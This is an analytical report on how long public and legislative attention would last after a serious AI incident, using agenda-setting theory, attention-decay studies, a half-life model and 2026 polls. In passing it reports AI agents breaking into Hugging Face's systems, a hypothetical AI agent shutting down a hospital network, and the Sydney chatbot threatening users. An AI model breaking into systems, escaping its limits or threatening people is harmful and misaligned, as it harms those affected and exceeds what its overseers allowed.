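# How long a policy window an AI incident would likely open

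## What is a policy window, and what opens and closes it?

A policy window is a limited period in which lawmakers have a real chance of adopting a proposal they had previously blocked. Political scientists use the idea to explain why governments can ignore a problem for years and then legislate on it within months. Disasters open many of these windows. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 10 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which phased in double hulls for tankers. Other disasters change the law little. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue of past technological scares by the research group AI Impacts, records no significant policy change on risky virus research after COVID-19, although a laboratory leak remained a possible origin of the pandemic, which killed millions.

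The practical question for AI is which of these patterns would follow a serious incident, because the time lawmakers stay willing to act limits what they can pass. In two years they could hold hearings, commission drafts and bargain with industry, but in six weeks they could pass only legislation that somebody had already written.

### Why public attention fades

In *Up and down with ecology* (1972), the best-known account of fading interest, the economist Anthony Downs observed that Americans seldom concentrate on a single domestic problem for long, even when it is serious and largely unsolved. He called this pattern the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages.

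In the pre-problem stage the harm already exists, and experts and campaigners know about it, but most people do not. A period of alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm follows, often after a crisis, when the public suddenly learns of the problem and politicians promise to solve it. People then begin to realise how much money significant progress would take and what some of them would have to give up. Interest gradually declines as some people grow discouraged, some avoid thinking about a threatening subject, and many get bored. By then a newer issue has usually alarmed the public. The problem then enters the post-problem stage, which Matthew Cahn, summarising the model, describes in Downs's phrase as "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest".

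Downs expected only some issues to follow this course, those in which only a minority suffers from the problem, the arrangements that cause the suffering also benefit a majority or a powerful few, and the subject has no lasting power to excite. AI fits the first two conditions fairly well, since very large numbers of people use AI products and some of the world's richest companies sell them. Whether AI has lasting power to excite is harder to judge. New models keep AI in the news, whereas sewage treatment did not keep water pollution there, so interest in AI safety might revive more often than interest in water pollution did.

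For anyone planning around a crisis, the riskiest stage is when people realise what a solution would require. Legislators can easily support a proposal to "do something about AI", but their enthusiasm is harder to sustain once they learn that a licensing rule would delay products their voters use. Downs let the length of each stage vary with the issue, so his model predicts the order of events but not their timing. He also noted that the agencies and programmes governments create during the alarm usually outlive it, so even a short burst of attention can matter for decades.

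### Why a window needs three streams

The political scientist John Kingdon explained why the attention Downs described so often leads to no change in policy. His 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* drew on his study of federal policy on health care and transport, and described policymaking as three streams of activity that run largely independently of one another.

The problem stream consists of conditions that people want government to fix. Officials notice these through statistics, complaints about existing programmes, or disasters. In the policy stream, civil servants, academics and lobby groups draft, criticise and revise proposals, often years before anyone in power asks for them. The politics stream consists of the national mood, elections, changes of personnel and pressure from organised interests. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, summarising Kingdon, describe a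 policy window as an often fleeting opportunity to couple the three streams.

According to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), the coupling requires high attention to a problem, a viable solution, and policymakers with both the motive and the opportunity to choose it. Suppose that an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks on its own) shuts down a hospital network. If nobody has worked out which companies should owe which duties, legislators can hold angry hearings but have no bill to vote on. If a good bill exists but the majority party has promised not to regulate AI, the bill stays in committee. Without the incident, party leaders would give the floor time to something more pressing, even if they had a good bill and a sympathetic majority.

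The requirement is harder to meet because policymakers' attention often moves to another problem before anyone can consider options from scratch, so specialists may need to prepare solutions in advance. Cairney and Zahariadis write that many windows for major change open, but most close before anyone uses them. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* repeats for students Kingdon's point that anyone who misses a window must wait for the next.

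The Global Family Research Project's *Evaluation Based on Theories of the Policy Process* reads the model less strictly, saying that successful agenda setting needs only two of the three elements to come together at a critical time. The two readings are probably compatible, because getting onto the agenda is different from passing a law. A frightening incident and a public in the mood for action may be enough to get a subject in front of a committee, but a statute also needs text that a majority will accept.

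Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, which draws on a summary of Kingdon's book, lists what opens a window: a new problem or a new definition of an old one, a change of administration or parliament, or a shift in the national mood. Some of these, such as elections, come on a known date. Its list of what closes a window is more instructive:

- people believe that the problem has been dealt with;
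- people conclude that the effort is going nowhere;
- the crisis passes, or a key person leaves office;
- no single alternative emerges.

A policy window can close even while the crisis is fresh in memory, because a small step has made further action seem less necessary. After an AI incident, a president might sign a narrow order, or the leading companies might make a voluntary pledge, and legislators could then tell voters that the problem was being dealt with. Division among advocates can also close a window. If one camp wants licences, another wants liability and a third wants a moratorium, legislators may face three proposals with a third of the support each.

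Policy windows are usually brief, but there may be exceptions. In *Agenda-setting and Multiple Streams*, Zahariadis asks whether policy can change when a window stays open continuously, and uses United States national security policy as a case of what he calls a window with a long shadow. How long politicians stay receptive could therefore depend partly on whether they come to treat AI as a security threat or as a consumer technology.

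Some writing on AI uses the phrase more loosely. Stix and Maas (2021) warn in *Bridging the Gap* of a "closing window of opportunity", by which they mean all the formative years of AI policy, before framings and interest groups become entrenched. That period can begin without an incident. This report is about the shorter window that follows a shock.

### What counts as a focusing event

Kingdon thought that problems usually need a push before people in government notice them. He called this push a focusing event, which could be a crisis or disaster, a powerful symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. For example, a senator losing money to a scammer who used an AI-generated voice would count.

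Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studies disasters, narrowed the term "focusing event" so that researchers could count cases. His book *After Disaster* examined earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Under his 1997 definition, which *During Disaster* (2021) takes as its starting point, a *potential* focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, and people can reasonably see it as harmful or as a sign of greater harm to come. The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time.

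The word "potential" means that an event can meet Birkland's definition whatever its consequences, so an observer can check for the defining features within days, before anyone knows whether the event changed any votes. Simultaneity matters because officials and industry groups then have no head start in playing the event down. Birkland (2018) later argued that Kingdon's original picture had been too broad, and that other scholars had adopted only one part of it, the sudden, unpredictable event that "bowls over everything on the agenda".

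AI incidents fit this definition unevenly. A company that discovers misconduct by its own AI system may know about it for days or weeks before telling anyone, and can announce it with its own explanation and a list of fixes. The victims may be scattered across many countries, leaving no single disaster site for politicians to visit. Some AI harms also build up slowly. *During Disaster* extends the concept to long crises, and that version may suit a series of related AI failures better than one based on sudden disasters such as earthquakes.

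A focusing event is a sudden, harmful or alarming event that brings a problem to the attention of the public and policymakers at the same time.

### Three clocks

After a crisis, people may use "the window" to mean the period of public and media attention, the period of activity on the official agenda, or the period in which a law can pass, and each of these has its own timing.

Public and media attention starts first. Researchers can track it through news stories, web searches and opinion polls, and can describe its decline with a half-life, the time it takes for attention above its long-run level to drop by half.

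The official agenda consists of hearings, inquiries, bills and agency consultations. It starts later than public attention because committees need time to call witnesses and draft questions. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested Downs's model on the activity of American government organisations and found that this activity peaked either during the peak of public concern or immediately after it. The finding is about organisations rather than bills, so it supports a delay but doesn't show how long the delay would be for legislation.

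The chance of enactment is a separate matter. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) defines successful adoption as officials selecting one of the competing ideas on the agenda and formally making it public policy. After a shock, dozens of bills may reach the agenda without any becoming law. The usual measure is the enactment lag, the time from an event to the signing of a law that responds to it. A law can still pass after the public has lost interest, because party leaders who have committed to a bill can finish it quietly or attach it to a budget. A bill can also fail while the public still cares, because in the United States every unfinished bill dies when a two-year Congress ends.

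The policy window that followed the Tuskegee syphilis scandal looks much longer when timed by the law than by newspaper coverage. Doctors in the study had left hundreds of Black men untreated for decades to observe the disease. The public learned of it in 1972, Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974, and the commission that the act created issued its ethical principles, the Belmont Report, in 1978.

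Which clock matters most depends on what lawmakers want to pass. An emergency measure, meaning a quick, narrow act such as an order, a directive or a short statute, can pass in days or weeks, while alarm is at its peak. A framework statute, meaning a broad law that sets lasting duties and names a body to enforce them, usually takes longer, so its passage depends on the slower clocks. A forecast of how long lawmakers would stay willing to act on AI therefore needs three estimates, one for each clock.

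### Warning shots and kinds of incident

People who worry about catastrophic AI often hope, or fear, that a smaller accident will come first and wake governments up. They call this a warning shot, meaning an AI incident that reveals a larger danger while there is still time to act on it. One definition that AI Impacts collected is narrower and covers only a global catastrophe that makes people more concerned about later and worse ones, which would exclude even an alarming computer break-in. AI Impacts prefers the term "warning sign" for any event that raises concern about the risk of such a catastrophe, whatever harm the event did.

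The essayist Gwern has objected that the notion of a warning shot is circular. He was writing about Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that threatened some of its users in 2023 and that many people found funny. He argued that calling an event a warning shot is an interpretation rather than an observation. A sceptic who promises to take the danger seriously after a warning shot has therefore agreed only to change his mind once something convinces him. And since nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, he can always dismiss it as a minor bug that engineers have since patched.

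The objection is strong against anyone who expects warning shots to settle the argument. It is weaker if we use Birkland's method and sort incidents by features that people can check, leaving open whether anyone heeded the warning. Deaths and cost are two such features, but neither reliably predicts the political response. AI Impacts rates the harm from the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident as too small to measure, yet no new American nuclear plant began construction for decades afterwards. Utilities had already cancelled many plants, so the accident reinforced a trend. The cloning of Dolly the sheep hurt nobody and had little to do with crops, but the catalogue lists it among the causes of Europe's resistance to genetically modified food. The catalogue collects events that activists managed to use, and by its own account, some of them were studied only lightly. It shows that small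 harms can have large effects, but not how often they do.

AI incidents have already led to modest policy changes. Stix and Maas credit high-profile cases of discrimination, opacity and surveillance with several of them, including the pushback against a discriminatory algorithm in British visa decisions and a Californian law that requires bots to identify themselves. Each response addressed little more than the complaint that prompted it. Something else would have to prompt a law on the most capable general-purpose systems, and how clearly people can trace the harm to AI is likely to matter as much as the harm itself. Three kinds of incident differ enough in these respects to need separate estimates.

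In a contained breach, an AI system breaks into computers or escapes its limits, but people stop it and nobody is hurt. One example is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI's agents. Such an event can be sudden and alarming, but people can only argue that greater harm will follow, and the sceptic Gwern describes already has a reply to that argument.

A disputed attack does serious economic damage, for instance by halting a payment network for a week, while investigators disagree about AI's role. The AI may have acted on its own, criminals may have used it as a tool, or it may have been incidental to an ordinary software failure. Everyone agrees there is a problem, but not on what it is, and legislators may well focus on a cybersecurity bill.

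A mass-casualty event that AI clearly caused would satisfy every part of Birkland's definition. The public's realisation of what regulation costs would also be less of an obstacle, because people would weigh that cost against the number of deaths. Legislators would still need a draft law to vote on.

An incident can move from one kind to another as facts come out. If an official inquiry established, four months after a disputed attack, that an AI system had planned it, the finding could act as a second shock, meaning a later event or disclosure that raises attention again before it has faded. If the inquiry took two years, few people might still be paying attention when it ended.

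## How fast does attention to a shock fade?

After most sudden events, public attention halves within a few days and comes close to its old level within about two weeks, though a small remainder can last for months. The evidence comes mainly from daily counts of page views, web searches and news articles. None of the studies measured legislators' attention, so anyone forecasting a policy window also has to assume how much public interest legislators need before they act.

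How fast attention fades also depends on what researchers measure. According to *Measuring the impact of hits* (2026), readers' comments on individual BBC news items decline on a timescale of 195 minutes, or a half-life of about two and a quarter hours. A news story lasts longer than any one article about it because editors keep publishing new ones, and a political issue can outlast dozens of stories. A half-life for "attention to AI" therefore means little unless we know whether it describes an article, a story or an issue.

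### Wikipedia readers after air crashes

Air crashes are a good test case because they closely fit Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event, and their dates and death tolls are usually known exactly. In *Dynamics and Biases of Online Attention*, García-Gavilanes, Tsvetkova and Yasseri (2016) studied daily views of 206 English and 80 Spanish Wikipedia articles about crashes. They adjusted the counts for Wikipedia's overall traffic and followed each article for 50 days after its views first peaked.

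They then put each article's counts on a logarithmic scale and fitted three connected straight lines to them. A straight line on this scale means that attention falls by the same percentage every day, so the slope of the first line gives the speed of the early decline. The first phase ends where the first line meets the second, which was usually 3 to 10 days after the peak.

The half-lives ranged from 0.3 to 24 days in English and from 0.3 to 30 days in Spanish. These figures are somewhat too long because the paper calculates a half-life as one divided by the slope, which gives the time attention takes to fall to 37% of its starting value rather than 50%. If the paper used natural logarithms, the longest true half-lives are about 17 days in English and 21 in Spanish.

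The number of deaths made no difference to how fast attention fell or how long the first phase lasted, but it did affect the height of the peak. Among English Wikipedia articles on crashes that killed more than about 40 people, peak views rose steeply with the death toll (a correlation of 0.71). Below that number, there was no relationship. For the same number of deaths, a crash involving a North American airline drew about 50 times as many views on English Wikipedia as one involving an African airline. Among the deadlier crashes, those with higher peaks also had more attention weeks later.

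If AI incidents behave like air crashes, a deadlier one would attract more attention at the start, and perhaps more in the long run, but the early decline would be just as quick. The comparison is quite uncertain, because air crashes are familiar and have agencies whose job is to investigate them, while the first mass-casualty AI incident would be new to everybody. Page views also measure curiosity more than political demand. A reader who only looks up the death toll counts as much as one who then writes to a senator, and many readers of English Wikipedia cannot vote in the country considering a policy.

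García-Gavilanes and colleagues also report that their lines fitted attention to some crashes badly, mostly because something newsworthy, such as the discovery of the aircraft's black box, happened soon afterward. Advocates of regulation would hope for this kind of second shock, which a smooth curve leaves out.

### Fast forgetting, then slow forgetting

In most of this research, attention falls quickly at first and slowly later. In 2019, Cristian Candia and colleagues proposed an influential explanation that distinguishes communicative memory, which people sustain by talking to each other, from cultural memory, which survives in records such as books and films. Conversation about a song or a scientific paper fades, and after that people come across it mainly through records. Their curve, the sum of a fast and a slow exponential decline, fitted citations of papers and patents and the online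 popularity of songs, films and athletes' biographies.

Their timescale was years, however. Songs stayed in communicative memory for about 5.6 years and biographies for 20 to 30, so the curve is of little direct help to a legislator wondering whether voters will still care about a disaster next month. Igarashi, Okada and colleagues (2022), in *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point*, looked for the same pattern from day to day. They collected 300 days of English Wikipedia views for earthquakes, air crashes, mass murders, terrorist attacks and the deaths of well-known people, and fitted this curve:

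S(t) = C1·e^(−βt) + C2·t^(−α)

S(t) is views t days after the peak, as a share of views at the peak. In the first term, attention falls by a constant percentage each day. The second term is a power law, in which the percentage lost each day keeps shrinking. C1 and C2 set the sizes of the two terms.

The rate β was close to 0.4 a day in all five categories, so the fast part halves about every 1.7 days. The exponent α was around 0.3, and the slow part overtook the fast part 10 or 11 days after the peak. The similarity across categories is striking, given how differently people react to an earthquake and to the death of an actor. However, these results cover only events that readers noticed quickly, because Igarashi and colleagues dropped any event whose views peaked five or more days after it happened. They would have excluded an AI break-in that a company disclosed a week after it happened.

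Neither of these curves includes a floor, the level at which attention settles after a spike, but the one in *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (West, Leskovec and Potts, 2021) does. The study counted daily mentions of 2,362 public figures in English-language news and on Twitter for a year before and a year after each person's death. Mentions in the news typically jumped to about 95 times their earlier level, then fell sharply. A power law plus a constant, which represents the floor, fitted the average curve better than eight alternatives. The power-law part fell below the constant after 14 days in the news and 18 on Twitter.

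For the average person, that constant was almost exactly the level of attention before death. The exceptions were 7% of people in the news and 11% on Twitter, mostly already well known, whose attention stayed far higher for the rest of the year. Attention to dead celebrities is a poor guide to technology policy, but the result is some reason to look for evidence in the AI data before concluding that public attention to AI has had a lasting rise.

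### How long stories last in searches and news

Web searches follow a similar pattern. Axios' *What captured America's attention in 2018* (2019) used Google Trends data to time the year's big stories from the first day of unusually high search interest until the searches died down. The median was 7 days. Interest in the shooting at the *Capital Gazette* newspaper vanished almost immediately, while interest in the midterm elections lasted longest, at 43 days. Axios' *The insane news cycles of 2019* (2019) reported that the surges for that year's biggest events lasted about a week.

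If a story's searches take 7 days to fall to 5% of their peak, they have halved a little more than four times, so their half-life is under two days. That is close to the 1.7 days implied by the Wikipedia data. Treating a week-long news cycle as a 7-day half-life would overestimate how long attention lasts by a factor of about four.

News coverage can last longer than searches. In *When it Rains, it Pours*, Litterer, Jurgens and Card (2023) used a language model to group 4.2 million American online news articles from April 2020 to December 2021 into stories. They counted a story as a "media storm" if it ran for at least a week and at least five outlets each gave it 3% or more of their coverage over some three-day period. They found 98 storms, which lasted from 7 to 54 days, with a median of 11 and a mean of 15. Coverage typically rose for about three days, fell steadily until day 10 and then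 declined much more gradually.

Most stories never became storms, and the definition excludes anything shorter than a week, so 11 days is the typical length of a very big story. The method also compares only articles published less than eight days apart, so a story that drops out of the news for eight days or more and then returns counts as two.

Thirteen storms peaked on or after day 15, and eight of those concerned events whose dates people could anticipate, such as a court case, an election or a bill passing through Congress. Coverage of the trial of Derek Chauvin, the Minneapolis police officer who murdered George Floyd, peaked 48 days after the story broke, when the jury returned its verdict. Legislators can therefore create some of the attention they respond to, because a scheduled hearing or vote gives journalists a reason to return to the subject. The Functional Art (2019), a blog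 by one of the designers who worked on the Axios search data, makes a similar point about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the Supreme Court. Stories with several peaks usually last longer because the media keep exposing people to them.

The most recent measurement is also the most relevant to legislation. In *Tracking the Temporal Dynamics of News Coverage of Catastrophic and Violent Events*, Lugos and Gruppi (2026) collected 126,602 articles on twelve deadly events in the United States between 2019 and 2025. Six were natural disasters or fires, and six were attacks, such as the Uvalde school shooting. For each event, they calculated the share of articles that appeared each day from a week before to 30 days after. The daily share peaked on day 5 at about 8% for disasters and 9% for attacks, against a baseline of 3%, and was back at the baseline after 10 days.

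They also tracked which words stood out in the coverage. After attacks, the early articles were about victims, police and the shooting itself. By day 5 "firearm", "racism" and "extremism" had become more prominent, but "legislation" stood out only by day 30. On this evidence, journalists turn to what the law should be about three weeks after most of the coverage has ended. The measure compares words within each day's coverage, so a few articles about a gun bill could make "legislation" prominent on a quiet day, and the sample is only twelve events. Still, the pattern is bad for advocates, because legislators hear most about an event before there is much public discussion of what to do about it.

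Attention fades even faster in countries where the event did not happen. German newspapers' coverage of Brazilian landslides and wildfires came mostly in spikes of one or two days, according to *The Newsworthiness of Brazilian Distress* (2026). A few subjects, such as the Amazon fires and the collapse of the Brumadinho dam, drew far more coverage and kept returning to the news. European legislators might see only a few days of headlines about a serious AI incident in the United States, unless European victims or companies were involved.

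### Is attention fading faster than it used to?

Much of the data on fading attention is several years old, and attention may fade faster now. In *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues (2019) examined 43 billion tweets and listed the 50 most-used hashtags in every hour. Hashtags that made the list spent an average of 17.5 hours on it in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. They peaked about as high as before, but rose and fell more steeply.

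The researchers found similar changes in cinema ticket sales, Google searches, Reddit comments and a century of phrases in books. They explained the trend with a model in which topics compete for a fixed amount of attention. People imitate each other, so a new topic grows until they have consumed so much about it that they get bored and turn to fresher topics. When people produce and consume content faster, each topic goes through this cycle more quickly.

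Views of Wikipedia pages and citations of scientific papers showed little or no acceleration, which suggests that half-lives from Wikipedia data may have stayed more accurate than those from social media. The hashtag result also measures rank rather than interest. A hashtag can drop out of the top 50 because something else became more popular, even if just as many people still use it. Legislators who follow an issue through their committee staff may hardly notice the faster turnover, but those who choose their subjects from what is trending would have less time to act on them.

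### A model of how long attention stays high

A simple formula turns a half-life into a number of days. Let A0 be attention at its peak, F the attention floor and h the attention half-life in days. Attention t days after the peak is then

A(t) = F + (A0 − F)·2^(−t/h)

On day zero the last factor is 1, so attention equals A0. The excess above the floor then halves every h days.

Suppose legislators will give time to a subject only while attention to it is above some threshold T. To find the day on which attention falls to that level, set A(t) equal to T, subtract F from both sides, divide by A0 − F and take logarithms to base 2. The result is

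t = h·log2((A0 − F)/(T − F))

If attention peaks at 100 and decays toward a floor of 5, it reaches a threshold of 20 when its excess over the floor has shrunk from 95 to 15. That is a factor of 6.3, or about 2.7 half-lives. Attention stays above the threshold for about 19 days if the half-life is 7 days, and about 80 days if it is 30.

These inputs are illustrative. The peak of 100 only sets the scale, and the threshold of 20 is a guess, since nobody has measured how much public attention a legislature needs. The threshold is probably also different for an emergency measure and a framework statute. To show which inputs matter most, the table gives the number of days attention stays above the threshold when one input changes and the others stay the same. One column uses the 1.7-day half-life that the Wikipedia data imply for the fast phase.

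| Inputs | Half-life 1.7 days | Half-life 7 days | Half-life 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 100, floor 5, threshold 20 | 5 | 19 | 80 |
| Peak 200 | 6 | 26 | 111 |
| Threshold 10 | 7 | 30 | 127 |
| Floor 15 | 7 | 29 | 123 |
| Floor 19 | 11 | 44 | 190 |
| Floor 20 | never falls below | never falls below | never falls below |

Doubling the half-life doubles how long attention lasts. The height of the peak matters much less. An incident that attracts twice as much attention holds it for roughly one extra half-life, and one that attracts ten times as much holds it for a little over three, or about 23 days if the half-life is 7 days. Attention to deadlier air crashes peaked higher but didn't decline more slowly, so a terrible AI incident might give legislators a few extra weeks, and only because of its higher peak.

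As the floor approaches the threshold, the denominator T − F shrinks towards zero and the time attention stays above the threshold grows without limit. At a floor of 19 and a half-life of 7 days, that time is 44 days. If the floor reaches the threshold of 20, attention never falls below it and, on this model, the window never closes. A modest permanent rise in concern can therefore keep the window open longer than an enormous spike. In practice the window could still close for other reasons, such as a voluntary pledge by the companies.

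For attention to stay above the threshold for a year, with a peak of 100 and a floor of 5, its half-life would have to be about 137 days. Every air crash in the Wikipedia data had a far shorter half-life in its first phase. If legislators pass a law a year after a shock, attention left over from the original spike is unlikely to be the reason. More likely, the floor was high, a later event renewed attention, or the bill's sponsors no longer needed public pressure.

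### Repeated shocks

AI incidents may come in series, and the model can include that. Suppose that an equally alarming incident happens every k days, that each adds A0 to whatever attention is left, and that there is no floor. Let r = 2^(−k/h), the fraction of a spike that survives from one incident to the next. Just before a new incident, the last one contributes A0·r, the one before it A0·r², the one before that A0·r³, and so on. In a long series these contributions add up to

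A0·r/(1 − r)

With an incident every 14 days and a half-life of 7 days, a quarter of the attention remains when the next incident arrives (r = 1/4). If each incident adds 100, attention falls to 25 before the second incident, 31 before the third and 33 before the fourth. It then levels off, with low points of about 33 (a third of A0) and peaks of about 133. With a threshold of 20, attention would stay above the threshold throughout, whereas attention from a single incident would fall below it in 16 days.

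More generally, the low points stay above the threshold as long as the interval between incidents is shorter than h·log2(1 + A0/T). For a threshold of 20, that limit is about 18 days with a 7-day half-life and 78 days with a 30-day half-life. With the 1.7-day half-life, an equally alarming incident would have to occur every four days. Monthly incidents would keep attention continuously high only if interest faded much more slowly than Wikipedia readers' interest in air crashes usually does.

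The formula treats each shock as independent of the others. This is probably wrong, but it is hard to say whether it leads the formula to overestimate or underestimate attention. *Memory Remains* (García-Gavilanes, Mollgaard and colleagues, 2016) measured how a new air crash sends readers back to articles on old ones. After the Germanwings crash of 2015, views rose for the article on an American Airlines crash of 2001. For the nine most-viewed recent crashes, the paper estimated that the extra views of older articles came to 1.56 times the views of the articles on the new crashes. The ratio was still 1.03 after excluding older articles with a direct link from the new one. If AI incidents work the same way, each new one would revive interest in earlier ones, and the simple sum would underestimate total attention.

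But repeated incidents can also bore people. In Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues' model, the more people have recently consumed about a topic, the harder it is for that topic to grow. A fifth break-in by an AI agent may look like the fourth, in which case each would add less than A0. Perhaps a series keeps attention up when each incident is worse than the last or affects somebody new, but none of these studies tested that.

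### What changes when the decline slows down

The half-life model assumes that attention declines towards the floor at a constant rate, but in the Wikipedia and news data that rate falls over time. How much this changes the answer depends on the threshold.

The curve of Igarashi and colleagues has a fast part, which typically decays at a rate of 0.4 a day, and a slow part, which typically has an exponent of 0.3. If the fast part starts at 100 and the slow part is just large enough to overtake it on day 10, attention drops below 20 after about four days. The slow part makes no practical difference to that estimate because it contributes only two or three points at that stage.

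With a lower threshold of 1, the fast part alone would drop below it after about 12 days, but the two parts together stay above it for about 75. The slow part shrinks only by half from day 10 to day 100, while an exponential decline with a 7-day half-life would cut attention by a factor of more than 7,000 over the same period. So legislators have a few days if they need a public outcry, since the slow part is then irrelevant, but they may have months if they need only a small audience that still remembers the shock.

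A power law also has no single half-life. With the exponent of 1.34 that West and colleagues found for news, attention takes 7 days to halve from its level on day 10 and 20 days to halve from its level on day 30. Extrapolating from a half-life measured in the first week will underestimate how much attention remains in the third month, while using one measured in the third month will badly overestimate how long the initial alarm lasts. Forecasters should therefore state which point in the decline their half-life comes from.

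Choosing between the curves is difficult. Igarashi and colleagues compared four formulas and found that all of them fitted the Wikipedia data almost equally well, though one with a constant floor did slightly better than their own for mass murders and celebrity deaths. The difference matters later on, because a pure power law eventually falls below any threshold, while a curve whose floor is above the threshold never does.

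We also don't know who is still reading after three months. Igarashi and colleagues derive their slow phase by assuming a separate group of people with long-lasting interest, but they had only total page views, not data on individual readers. The remaining readers might be students and people who arrived by accident, or they might include victims' relatives, campaigners and committee staff. A hundred people like these could matter more to a bill than a hundred thousand who read the article on the first day.

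## How long has public attention to AI events lasted?

Nobody appears to have published a half-life for public attention to any major AI event, so how long it lasts is still partly guesswork. Opinion polls provide rougher evidence. In every month from January to September 2026, about 1% of Americans or fewer named technology as the country's most important problem, including the two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But when pollsters asked about AI directly, around half of Americans said they were very concerned about it or that it was very important to their vote.

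Some of these results measure salience, which is whether a subject comes to mind without prompting, and others measure concern, which is how much it worries people once somebody mentions it. A focusing event can open a policy window by raising salience, even among people who were already concerned. Concern about AI is high, but its salience is very low.

### Five events and no decay curve

Several events since 2022 are obvious candidates for measuring how long public attention to AI lasts. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 an open letter called for AI laboratories to pause training their largest models for six months, and in May a one-sentence statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its model, Claude, to automate much of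 an espionage campaign. Anthropic announced a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, and the Hugging Face breach followed in July.

Google publishes an index of search interest and Wikipedia publishes daily page views, so anyone could fit attention curves to these events, as researchers have done for air crashes. Until somebody does, the safest assumption is that attention to the letters, the disclosure and the breach halved within days, as it does for other sudden news.

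Attention to ChatGPT probably didn't peak early, as attention to an air crash does. Everyone learns of a crash at about the same time, but people heard about ChatGPT from friends over several months and then kept using it. Many people also open a website by typing its name into a search engine, so searches for "ChatGPT" partly reflect use of the product. The half-life of those searches would describe the product's popularity rather than attention to an event.

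Polls on economic worries show no sudden reaction to ChatGPT's release or to the first letter. In Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public's Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026), the share of American adults who were very concerned about people being unable to find jobs was 29% in October 2022, 30% in January 2023 and 27% at the start of April 2023. The largest rise came later, from 31% in January 2024 to 40% that September, and the share had reached 48% by October 2026. The question doesn't mention AI, and ordinary layoffs could change the answers, so these figures are evidence only against the idea that ChatGPT or the letter quickly made many people afraid for jobs.

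### What Gallup's monthly question recorded

Every month the polling company Gallup asks a sample of American adults to name the most important problem facing the country. Respondents answer in their own words and can name more than one. Gallup's published table has no category for AI. The closest is "Advancement of computers/technology", which the table below compares with two subjects that rose and fell in the same year. All figures are percentages of adults for 2026.

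| Problem named | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers/technology | <0.5 | <0.5 | <0.5 | 1 | <0.5 | <0.5 | <0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| War in the Middle East | 1 | <0.5 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Immigration | 10 | 20 | 14 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 12 | 10 | 10 |

The figure in the technology row rose in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and fell back in May. It rose again in the August survey, the first to start after the breach, and stayed at that level in September. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that attention to the model lasted less than a month and attention to the breach lasted at least two months.

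The numbers are too small to support that interpretation. Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 people in July, so a result below 0.5% means fewer than six of them, and 1% means between six and 17. One more person could change the published figure. If the true share had been 0.5% all year, the published figure would have switched between the two values by chance, much as it did. If chance alone had put three results of 1% in those nine months, August and September would both be among them in one case out of 12, so the 1% results in those two months are weak evidence that something changed after July.

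Some worry about AI may also fall under other rows. An answer that AI is taking people's jobs could be counted under unemployment, and a fear of AI-driven hacking under national security. Neither row had a lasting rise after July. Unemployment went from 1% to 2% and back to 1%, while national security stayed at 1%.

Gallup's July survey ran from 1 to 19 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the breach only on 16 July, so most respondents had probably answered before the disclosure. The August survey began on 3 August, 18 days after it. If attention to the breach had a 1.7-day half-life, as Wikipedia readership did after other shocks, less than a thousandth of the spike would have remained by then. With a 7-day half-life, about a sixth would have remained in early August and about 1% at the start of September. A monthly poll would therefore miss a typical news spike. If the August and September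 readings do reflect a real rise, a higher baseline of attention or fresh news is more likely to have caused it than the July spike.

The table is even less informative about Anthropic's espionage disclosure. The technology row was below 0.5% in January and February 2026, two to three months after the disclosure, so any surge had gone by then. The disclosure also faced strong competition for attention from the economy. According to Gallup (2026), the share of adults naming an economic problem rose from 24% in October 2025 to 30% in November and 35% in December.

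The other two rows show that answers to the question change with events. The war with Iran began in February 2026. Mentions of war in the Middle East rose from under 0.5% that month to 8% in April, halved by June, fell to 3% in July and were back at 7% in September. Mentions of immigration doubled from 10% to 20% between January and February, then fell to 14% and 11%. If 10% was the normal level, the excess went from 10 points to 4 to 1. Gallup has not published a half-life for this excess, but a rough calculation from these figures gives about three weeks. Each reading could be off by around three points, so the true half-life might be two weeks or six.

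Three weeks is much longer than the day or two that page views suggest, and it may be closer to what politicians experience, because people can still consider something a serious problem after they stop reading about it. But wars and immigration disputes produce news every day, while a break-in that engineers have already contained does so only if investigators or journalists keep finding more.

### Why one poll finds 1% and another 56%

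By November 2026, poll results on AI ranged from 1% to 56%. The results differed because pollsters asked different questions, not because of sampling error. Large election surveys are precise. For example, the voter poll behind NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026) included interviews with tens of thousands of people and had a margin of error of 0.6 points.

| What people were asked | Who and when | Share |
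|---|---|---|
| Most important problem, in their own words (technology) | Adults, September | 1% |
| Biggest issue, one choice from a list of 16 | Voters, May | 2% |
| Biggest or second-biggest issue from the same list | Voters, May | 4% |
| Is limiting the construction of AI data centres very important, or the most important issue? | Registered voters, just before the election | 42% |
| Is AI very important to your vote? | Registered voters, October | 44% |
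| Are you very concerned about AI's role in the economy? | Adults, October | 50% |
| Were data centres (in some accounts, AI and data centres) a crucial or major factor? | Midterm voters, November | 56% |

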